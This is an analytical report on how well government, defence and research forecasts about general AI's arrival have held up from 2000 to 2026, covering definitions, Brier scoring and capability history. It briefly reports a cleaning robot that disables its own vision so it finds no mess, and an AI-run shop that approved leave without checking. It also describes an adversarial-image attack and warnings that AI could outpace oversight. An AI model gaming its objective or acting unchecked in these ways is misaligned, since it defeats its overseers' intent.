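# How reliable confident institutional claims about the arrival of general AI have been, 2000 to 2026

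## What was claimed, and how a claim about general AI can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Since 2000, governments, defence advisers, scientific societies and universities have told the public when general AI would arrive, or that it was a long way off. Many of these claims were confident, meaning that they gave a date, a bound or a direction and stated either no probability of being wrong or a very small one.

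These claims are hard to check against events because some have no deadline and others have deadlines in the 2030s or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, adds that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. By the autumn of 2026, whether AGI had arrived was itself in dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted test to use instead.

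### What would count as general AI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it afresh as a book title, and that his colleagues settled on it in 2002. Older statements tend to use the terms "human-level" or "strong" AI, and a reader has to work out what was meant.

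Later definitions were more explicit, but they differed. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". An October 2016 report from the Obama White House, as summarised by Slator, a news site for the translation industry, set it at behaviour "at least as advanced as a person" across the full range of cognitive tasks. The research group AI Impacts uses stricter definitions in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and both concern feasibility,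 not adoption. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two should arrive close together, yet the 2023 survey put the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 2047 and of FAOL at 2116.

Even careful readers can misread these labels. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules that out. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a much lower bar for HLMI, defining it as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues do usefully separate three moments: when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when people use it widely, and when it has visible effects on productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

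Forecasting platforms deal with the vagueness by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event has happened. These make a question answerable, but they can be too strict or too loose. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds both faults in the four conditions of the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The conditions require general robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities, but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

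A numerical score for generality depends on how its parts are combined. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score a system in ten cognitive domains, from general knowledge to long-term memory, and average the results, so that 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 or 58 (published figures differ by a point). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains, so multiplying the scores instead of adding them would have given it zero overall.

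Whether a claim about general AI proved right can depend on the standard used to check it. The White House report held that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, that machines are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They grade the evidence in three tiers, as summarised by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Current models pass the first two, and few humans would pass the third. By this standard, the White House was wrong within ten years.

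Its claim still holds under the HLMI definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked in November whether Anthropic's newest model matched most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and the larger part of most jobs, yet his answer was only "almost". A system that falls short of his definition cannot meet the HLMI definition, which covers every task.

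Part of this dispute is over whether "general" means broad or highly capable. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with early language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with language. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text. People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing whatever the machines do, so their disagreement does not prove that AGI has yet to arrive. Huxiu argues that it does, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the argument.

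### Four kinds of claim

Institutions have made at least four different kinds of claim about general AI, and evidence that settles one may leave another untouched.

The simplest kind of claim gives a date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such a claim can come true before the window closes, but it can't be proved wrong until then, and the window was still open in December 2026. Unless the forecaster defines "powerful" beforehand, sympathetic and hostile readers will score the claim differently.

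A lower bound, such as "not for decades", can be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed until the period ends. If "at least decades" means at least two decades, the White House's 2016 claim can't be confirmed until 2036. Some lower bounds give no date, so they can be proved wrong but never confirmed. For example, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in a commentary, Boden (2017), that AGI was "still a pipe dream" and "certainly not in our foreseeable future".

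Other claims are that a given approach cannot lead to general AI, however far developers take it. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Such a view implies nothing definite about timing, because another method might appear next year. The useful evidence is how larger systems perform on tasks that doubters said needed something new. Sarma and colleagues suggest unfamiliar reasoning problems, causal inference and long multi-step work. These claims are hard to check because developers keep adding new kinds of training and outside tools, and either side can then argue about whether the result is still the approach in question.

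The last kind of claim is advice that policy need not respond yet. It combines a forecast with a judgement about costs, so two officials who accept the same forecast can reasonably disagree about the advice. A government could be right that AGI is thirty years off and still be wrong to do nothing, if the preparations take thirty years or if dangerous abilities in hacking or biology come well before AGI. 80,000 Hours compares expert disagreement to an aeroplane that 30 percent of experts expect to explode, which would not be sensible to board even though the other 70 percent disagree. Testing this advice therefore requires asking how much probability it left for early arrival, how long a response would take, and whether the developments it set aside arrived before the response did.

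### Scoring forecasts that carry a probability

When forecasters state probabilities, their accuracy can be measured more precisely. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance will occur. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from the outcomes. It is the average of (p − o)² across all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

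Suppose three offices forecast in 2020 whether five milestones, A to E, would happen by 2025, and suppose that only A and B did.

| Invented forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical office | 5% for each of the five | 0.36 |
| Cautious office | 40% for each of the five | 0.24 |
| Well-informed office | 80% for A and B, 10% for C, D and E | 0.02 |

The sceptical office scored worse than a coin flip would have, because two of the five events it had given a 5 percent chance happened. The cautious office was perfectly calibrated on this tiny sample, but had no idea which milestones would be reached. If none of the five events had happened, the sceptical office would have had a nearly perfect score of 0.0025, so a good score from an uneventful period is weak evidence of skill.

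Most confident claims can't be scored this way because they don't include a probability. Someone else can assign one, such as 99 percent for "certainly", which gives a penalty of 0.98 if the claim turns out to be wrong. But the score then depends partly on that person's choice of number.

A single surprise also proves little. If an agency gives an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, the estimate may still have been exactly right. If ten independent events each have a 10 percent chance, three or more will occur about 7 percent of the time, so that result could just be bad luck. Five or more will occur only about once in 600 tries, so the better explanation for that result is that the probabilities were too low. An unbiased forecaster should also err in both directions, with some things arriving earlier than forecast and others later, so a run of surprises in the same direction is evidence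 of bias.

Forecast misses that share a cause are not independent. One advance in language models can make essay writing, translation and programming all arrive earlier than forecast, and ten early arrivals with one cause should count as closer to one miss than to ten. Misses are stronger evidence when they come from different years and kinds of task.

### Three partial tests

With no agreed arrival to score against, three kinds of indirect evidence remain.

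Milestones are narrower achievements that someone can check before general AI arrives. Researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2023 or 2024. In 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The AGI Society reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and that the company used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Misses like these are better evidence of how well a forecaster judges the pace of progress than of how far away general AI is, because a system can pass a famous milestone and remain narrow, as chess programs did. A machine that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be close to general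 AI or far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contains.

Claims are easiest to check once their deadlines have passed, but few have reached that point. Most claims that AGI would arrive by a year now past have failed under strict definitions, while claims from the same period that it would not arrive for a long time cannot yet be confirmed. Counting only expired claims would therefore make people who named early dates look worse than those who named very late ones, even if the late dates turn out to be further from the truth.

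Forecasts can be tested by how they are revised, and revisions are available for almost everyone who forecasts more than once. A forecaster who uses evidence well cannot know which way the next revision will go, because if they knew, they would make it now. Each year without AGI should push the expected date slightly later, though, as the early possibilities drop out. Large and repeated moves towards earlier dates therefore suggest that the first estimates were too late. The comparison works only if the question stays the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first AI Impacts survey, and the core definition of HLMI has not changed since. Over three surveys, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 and then, within a year, to 2047.

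A revised forecast is still only an opinion, and forecasters who read one another can all make the same new mistake. Some forecasts have also moved later. The Metaculus estimate moved later by two years during the year ending in February 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030.

### What AI could do, from 2000 to December 2026

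In 2000, the best-known achievement in AI was the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, three years earlier. The label "AI" covered chess programs and spam filters, each of which did only the one thing its engineers had built it to do. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

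By 2012 IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That year AlexNet, a neural network that could only name what was in a picture, won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Its win turned much of the field towards deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. The White House report that October listed games, translation and self-driving vehicles as areas of "remarkable progress" in narrow AI, but each was still handled by a separate system.

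By 2020, a single AI system could do a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained to predict the next piece of text, could write, translate and answer questions without separate training for each. It scored about 43 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent, and human experts score about 90 percent.

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on the same exam. Some of that score may come from having seen the questions in training, since GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57 percent of the time. It also scored zero in four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, including long-term memory storage and reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

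Late 2026 is much harder to describe with one number. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, drops a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models of that spring. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent through the standard interface and 99.9 percent through one that kept its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, an early model had scored about 8 percent, and Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a stronger OpenAI model that the company had not released.

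The weak results from the same months matter just as much when checking a claim about general AI. Astra completed 41.4 percent of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of automated work. According to Huxiu, its time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a system completes at a set success rate, was about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. An AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

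## Civilian government reports

On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council's AI subcommittee, which drafted the report, had members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Officials also held five public workshops and received 161 written comments, so the report's view of general AI reflected more than one adviser's opinion.

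The council gave this view about a page, writing that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It cited agreement among private-sector experts and the little progress made in many decades of attempts to extend narrow AI. It then advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". Nobody can confirm the date yet, but the events of the ten years since are evidence about whether the council's reasons and advice were sound.

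### How long "decades" is

In the covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within 20 years, or by October 2036. The White House kept the 20-year horizon in a follow-up report on automation and jobs in December 2016.

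The letter's "very unlikely" is more careful than the report's "will not be achieved", which allows no chance of being wrong. The press repeated the unqualified claim. On the day of release, Engadget told readers in *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) that general-intelligence systems "are decades away".

The two wordings also set different standards. The main text requires the full range of cognitive tasks, so one serious gap rules a system out. The letter requires only intelligence that is broadly applicable and comparable to a human's. Chen and colleagues' argument that machines already have human-level intelligence is a real challenge to the letter, but a much weaker one to the main text while AI systems still fail at ordinary work such as running a small shop.

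Halfway to the deadline, the strict claim still stands, but that supports it less than it seems to. Suppose Holdren and Smith meant a 10 percent chance that general AI would arrive by 2036. Someone who has held that view since 2016, and who thinks general AI has not yet come, should now give it at most a 10 percent chance of arriving in the remaining ten years, or about 5 percent if they had spread the risk evenly over the 20 years. Such a low estimate was easy to defend in 2016, when each AI system did one thing, but it is much harder to defend now that the newest model almost meets Mollick's definition of AGI. A forecaster who learned from the decade would no longer make the 2016 claim with the same confidence.

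### The experts behind the claim

The sources the council cited do not show experts agreeing on "at least decades". In a footnote to the claim, it gave a range of expert opinion from 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries away. Later in the report it cited a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Those respondents could also have thought it very unlikely by 2036, 20 years after the report, but if they put that chance at 10 percent, they must have seen at least a 40 percent chance of it arriving in the next four years. Part of the gap is explained by definitions, because the survey was Müller and Bostrom's, which used a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

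The council also named none of the private-sector experts it relied on, though some of the written comments hint at what it heard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a selection in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a scientific society, wrote that superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never come. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought general AI unlikely in the near term. Neither is a company, and the companies and laboratories in the selection, among them Boeing, OpenAI and Google's X, gave no dates in the passages MIRI chose. They wrote about safety research or ethics, and one firm, GoodAI, described how it was trying to build general AI. The selection can't show what all 161 respondents thought, but it does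 show that some of the doubt concerned superhuman machines, a higher bar than general AI as the council defined it.

The council had good reason to distrust early dates for general AI. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI "in the next 20 years". It also cited the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years to come true.

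But the same report also contained evidence that experts had underestimated progress. The council noted that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised them. On one image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The council allowed for the earlier over-optimism but made no visible allowance for these recent surprises. It had also read a review that found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding should lower confidence in any 20-year forecast, including a sceptical one.

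### Narrow AI and the "broad chasm"

The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI because each narrow problem seemed to need its own techniques, and a solution to one did not seem to generalise to the rest. This was a fair description of AI up to 2016, when even AlphaGo, the year's most famous system, could not translate a sentence.

The argument failed less than four years later, when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 was trained on one narrow task, predicting text. But text includes translations, arguments, recipes and computer code, and a model that predicts all of these well has to pick up some ability at each. Users can then ask for any of them in ordinary words.

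Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could tell that general AI might be approaching, and the report records their answers. Some said that systems would handle broader and less structured tasks, and the report's example was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected a single method to do work that had previously needed several. A third group looked for progress on particular technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. For instance, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

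By 2020 a single method had replaced several, and it brought something close to transfer learning. The match is not exact, because a language model has usually been trained on Chinese and Russian text too, not only English and Spanish. Housecleaning is the exception, because general robotic skill still lags behind other abilities.

The council argued that building outwards from narrow solutions had not led towards general behaviour. Developers have since moved towards general behaviour by building outwards from text prediction, although the systems of 2026 are arguably no longer one narrow method stretched further. This removes the council's main technical reason for thinking general AI was far away. It does not prove that general AI is close, since large gaps remain.

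The council recommended that its subcommittee watch for milestones, update the list as knowledge advanced, and report regularly to senior officials. It also asked industry to say when milestones were likely to be reached soon. Anyone who followed this advice would have had reason to revisit the forecast by about 2020.

### The advice on policy

The council also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that is right, the arrival date of general AI hardly matters for policy in that period. The argument fails if there is some useful early step that a government would take only if it expected very powerful systems.

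The advice on cyber defence has held up well, because better defences would have been worth having however far away general AI was. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack which forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The council also considered the problem of control. It quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on faults such as a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it won't find any mess. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops and now runs Anthropic. MIRI called the report "very promising",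 largely because it recommended research on longer-term risks.

The best contemporary objection came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had argued since 2002 for democratic control over AI. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he argued that the council had understated the scale of AI's impact. The council had written that many people compared AI's promise with the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was with the first life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He did not dispute the bound of "decades" and gave no date of his own.

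He argues that if brains produce minds, technology will in time produce artificial brains as good as ours and then better ones, which will do every job better and more cheaply than people. Human brains are roughly similar in intelligence, but artificial ones could differ as much as buildings or ships do. People's intelligence would then depend on the size of brain they could afford, and their wealth would depend on their intelligence. This feedback would leave a few very intelligent brains in charge. They would use language that ordinary humans could not follow, and everyone else would be shut out of the most important decisions.

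None of this gives a date for the arrival of general AI. Hibbard also suspected that officials knowingly understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence of their motives. The council recommended transparency for AI systems that state and local governments bought with federal grants. Hibbard's stronger point was that the public should have a right to know the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and that the government should look for powerful ones as it looks for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

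The case for inspecting private laboratories did depend on what a government expected of AI. A government that compares AI to mobile phones has little reason to inspect them, and Engadget reported that the council saw no need at the time for broad regulation of AI research. The council did warn that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, but its remedy was to ask industry to keep the government informed. Ten years later Burnham asked for something close to Hibbard's proposal. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants developers to be open about the risks they know of and to report incidents quickly, and he wants independent experts to check how they manage those risks.

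The advice also assumed plenty of warning. In an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quotes, Obama spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". He expected that our children or grandchildren "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out". Warning helps only if it leaves time to respond. Burnham hopes for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The group's leaders do not meet under that presidency until November 2027, and he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

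The council's position was reasonable as advice for the next few years. In 2016 there were no general-purpose models to inspect, and rules written then might have fitted later models badly. But the council failed to name a milestone at which long-term concerns should begin to influence policy.

### Official language by 2026

The council adopted a consensus on timing in 2016, but the main international review claimed none in 2026. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, had commissioned a series of scientific reports. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It called the overall path of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*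 (2026). It made no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes. This position is easier to defend than the one from 2016, but it gives officials less to act on, and hardly any later event could show it to be wrong.

Britain's position changed within months. Shortly before Burnham took office in July 2026, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. Experts outside the United States were already urging their governments to act, because the Trump administration had cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. On 30 November, Burnham put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown.

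His warning rested on advice from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times quotes them as saying they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They also thought that AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

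In 2016 the council's officials had cited expert opinion and the history of failed predictions. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute instead cited what AI companies were already doing. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work. These are the companies' own figures, and neither measures how much AI speeds up research. They are still better evidence about the near future than a consensus among unnamed experts, because anyone can check next year whether they have risen.

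The forecast is harder to check because Burnham gave no date and spoke of AI that builds itself rather than general AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research. A system could reach that point and still be unable to do most jobs, so Burnham's warning and the council's 20-year bound could both turn out to be right. The institute said only that capabilities "could" outpace control, so it will not have been wrong if they don't.

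As in 2016, some of the uncertainty did not reach the public. The AI Security Institute noted that there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs, but in the statement that the Prime Minister's Office published, he said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". In 2016 the range from 2030 to centuries was in a footnote, and readers of the news were told "decades away". Leaving out the uncertainty made the 2016 message more reassuring and Burnham's more alarming.

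The prime minister's office also wrongly described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". The earliest expert forecast in the council's footnote was 2030, and Anthropic gave the US government an earlier date in March 2025. In 2016 the White House gave little weight to the dates offered by people who expected rapid progress.

| Document | Claim | Stated confidence | What has happened since |
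|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, covering letter, October 2016 | No broadly human-level machine intelligence within 20 years | Arrival "very unlikely" | Some researchers say it has arrived; the period ends in 2036 |
| National Science and Technology Council, main text, October 2016 | General AI is at least decades away | No probability; presented as expert consensus | Still stands under the report's strict definition |
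| Same text | Extending narrow AI has made little headway | Flat statement | Fair in 2016; language models overtook it by 2020 |
| Same text | Long-term concerns should have little impact on policy | Flat statement | Sound on cyber defence; left out oversight of private developers |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | No forecast of a single path for general-purpose AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Nothing to score |
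| de Zoete and Burnikell, November 2026 | AI capabilities could outpace oversight and control | "Highly uncertain" | Too early to judge |
| Prime Minister's Office, November 2026 | The world is approaching a tipping point of self-building AI | No probability | Too early to judge; no date given |

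## Defence and intelligence assessments

Three months after the White House report, the US Department of Defense received similar advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the group described a revolution in AI but saw "no present signs" of one in AGI, and it advised the department to keep its AGI research modest. By November 2024, another advisory body wanted Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

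Neither body gave a date, so nobody can score their advice as a forecast. But readers can check their reasons, of which JASON gave many, against later events.

### What the Pentagon asked

The department's research and engineering office commissioned the study, and its officials were keener on AGI than the panel was. They wrote in their request that existing systems worked reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the military. They thought the department had to develop the science behind AGI to fix this.

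Defence officials asked JASON whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of any kind. The panel answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress was still coming one domain at a time. Asked whether machines could reason and plan in large, uncertain settings, it counted self-driving cars in cities as a partial success but denied that this came from any element of general intelligence. It said scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that people would trust, though it saw considerable potential for machines that represent a user's goals and plans. The officials also asked whether anyone could verify that such machines would do what people want, and the panel called the methods for this "immature".

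The panel heard from 17 people over three days in the summer of 2016, and seven of the talks had general or human-level AI in their titles. The panel found that, increasingly, only large organisations with huge data sets and many processors could do leading-edge research, but it took little formal evidence from such organisations. Only one speaker, Peter Norvig of Google, worked for a company.

### AGI as a goal and AGI as a research field

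JASON defined AGI as a small research area within AI whose members want to build machines that can do any task a human might do. This definition covers both a goal and a group of researchers. The panel was right that the group was small and making slow progress, but it mistakenly treated that slow progress as evidence about the goal, which people outside the group could also make progress towards. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s came out of deep learning, which the panel had expected to affect AGI "only modestly".

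The panel also used a second meaning of AGI, the ability to set independent goals, which helped it clear up confusion about "autonomous" weapons. For example, a South Korean sentry robot could demand a password and shoot anyone who got it wrong, but it was following rules people had given it. The panel said that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards AGI. That is fair under the second meaning, but a machine could do nearly all human cognitive work and still pursue only goals that people set for it. The panel's doubts could therefore prove wrong under the first definition even if they were right under the second.

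The department had little immediate use for AGI. Its strategy for keeping an advantage over rival powers relied on fast autonomous systems, human-machine teams, and networked weapons, and the panel judged that none of these depended on AGI. That judgment was about AGI's relevance to the strategy, and would have been sound advice for the next few years even if AGI had been close.

As with the White House report, public accounts of the study were more definite than the study itself. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wrote in its summary that sentient machines were "far over the horizon" and might remain fiction for ever. Neither phrase came from the panel. Motherboard presented the study as a reassurance, under the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. The panel had encouraged this reading by writing that most computer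 scientists found talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". It cited no survey for this, and one of its speakers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had signed the 2015 open letter on AI risks that the panel was discussing.

### Which technical doubts lasted

JASON doubted general AI mainly because AI advanced one domain at a time. The White House made the same argument, which no longer held after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. JASON's report already contained the key idea behind GPT-3. A short passage on language explained that engineers can train a network by feeding it sentences one word at a time, with the next word as the correct answer. The network's internal state then comes to represent everything it has read so far, and engineers can use that state to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. JASON treated this method as one of many tools for handling language. OpenAI later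 trained GPT-3 on essentially the same task, with a different network design and far more text.

Predicting the next word also removed a second doubt, at least for language. The panel had found that deep networks depended on large sets of labelled examples, such as photographs that people had tagged with the name of an animal. It knew of ways around this but regarded them as special cases. Next-word prediction needs no tagging because the next word is already in the text, so much of the internet could serve as training data.

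The panel also thought that available hardware limited how large networks could grow. Developers in 2016 sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors. The panel estimated that this training took between 10^18 and 10^21 operations and noted that doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. It expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to improve energy efficiency by only about 20 percent, with most further gains coming from better designs. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 300 times the top of the panel's range. Companies reached this scale partly by using thousands of chips for a single training run, which the panel did not consider. The panel had the data to extrapolate the trend, including a table of how networks had grown since 2012, but did not use it to examine what a much larger network might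 do.

Other doubts have weakened but not gone away, including one about learning from few examples. The panel described a test with an invented alphabet, in which a program with a built-in model of pen strokes could learn a character from a single example, while a deep network would need many. Language models can now pick up a new task from a few examples in a request, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Bach's complaint about how much text these systems need is a modern version of the same doubt.

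Reasoning in open settings has also improved unevenly. The panel gave the example of a street scene with an accordion player, where no machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's tip bag. It thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with a large enough record of human behaviour, which was a better guess than its summary suggested. Today's models can answer such questions about photographs, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show progress in unfamiliar settings. But the AI-run shop in San Francisco lost money for months, so long-term planning in messy settings is still a weakness.

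The JASON doubt that has held up best concerned the "ilities", the engineers' term for qualities such as reliability, maintainability, verifiability and resistance to attack. JASON thought deep learning might be inherently weak on these, because a network has millions or billions of learned numbers, and no one can work out from them how it will respond to every possible input.

The panel illustrated this with a picture of a panda that a network had correctly identified with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers calculated which tiny change to each pixel would push the network's answer most directly towards "gibbon", and added that pattern to the picture at a strength of 0.007. The new picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. The panel argued that with so many dimensions there will always be pockets of inputs that a network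 gets wrong. It thought some commercial systems could tolerate such mistakes but military ones probably could not, because the consequences are worse.

Larger models have not solved the problem. The tasks Astra can complete 80 percent of the time are much shorter than those it can complete 50 percent of the time, and many military tasks require a success rate far above 80 percent. Congress evidently thinks the Pentagon still lacks adequate tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a section of the law that requires a new team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. JASON had recommended in 2017 that the department help make AI a proper engineering discipline.

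### An error in the other direction

The panel was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. It wrote in its summary that deep learning had made them "practical" and that they were "now limited less by technology than by policy". Waymo, the leading American developer, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Arizona had welcomed such cars since 2015, so policy was not the main obstacle there.

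A later chapter of the same report was much closer to the truth. In it, the panel warned that autonomous ground vehicles for the military would need "at least a decade of challenging work". It listed hazards such as snow, old lane markings left over from roadworks, careless children, and windblown rubbish bins. It also asked what a convoy of driverless trucks should do if a traffic light changed when half of them had passed. The panel said that meeting 80 percent of the need was sometimes enough for a commercial product, but that many military applications needed the other 20 percent too.

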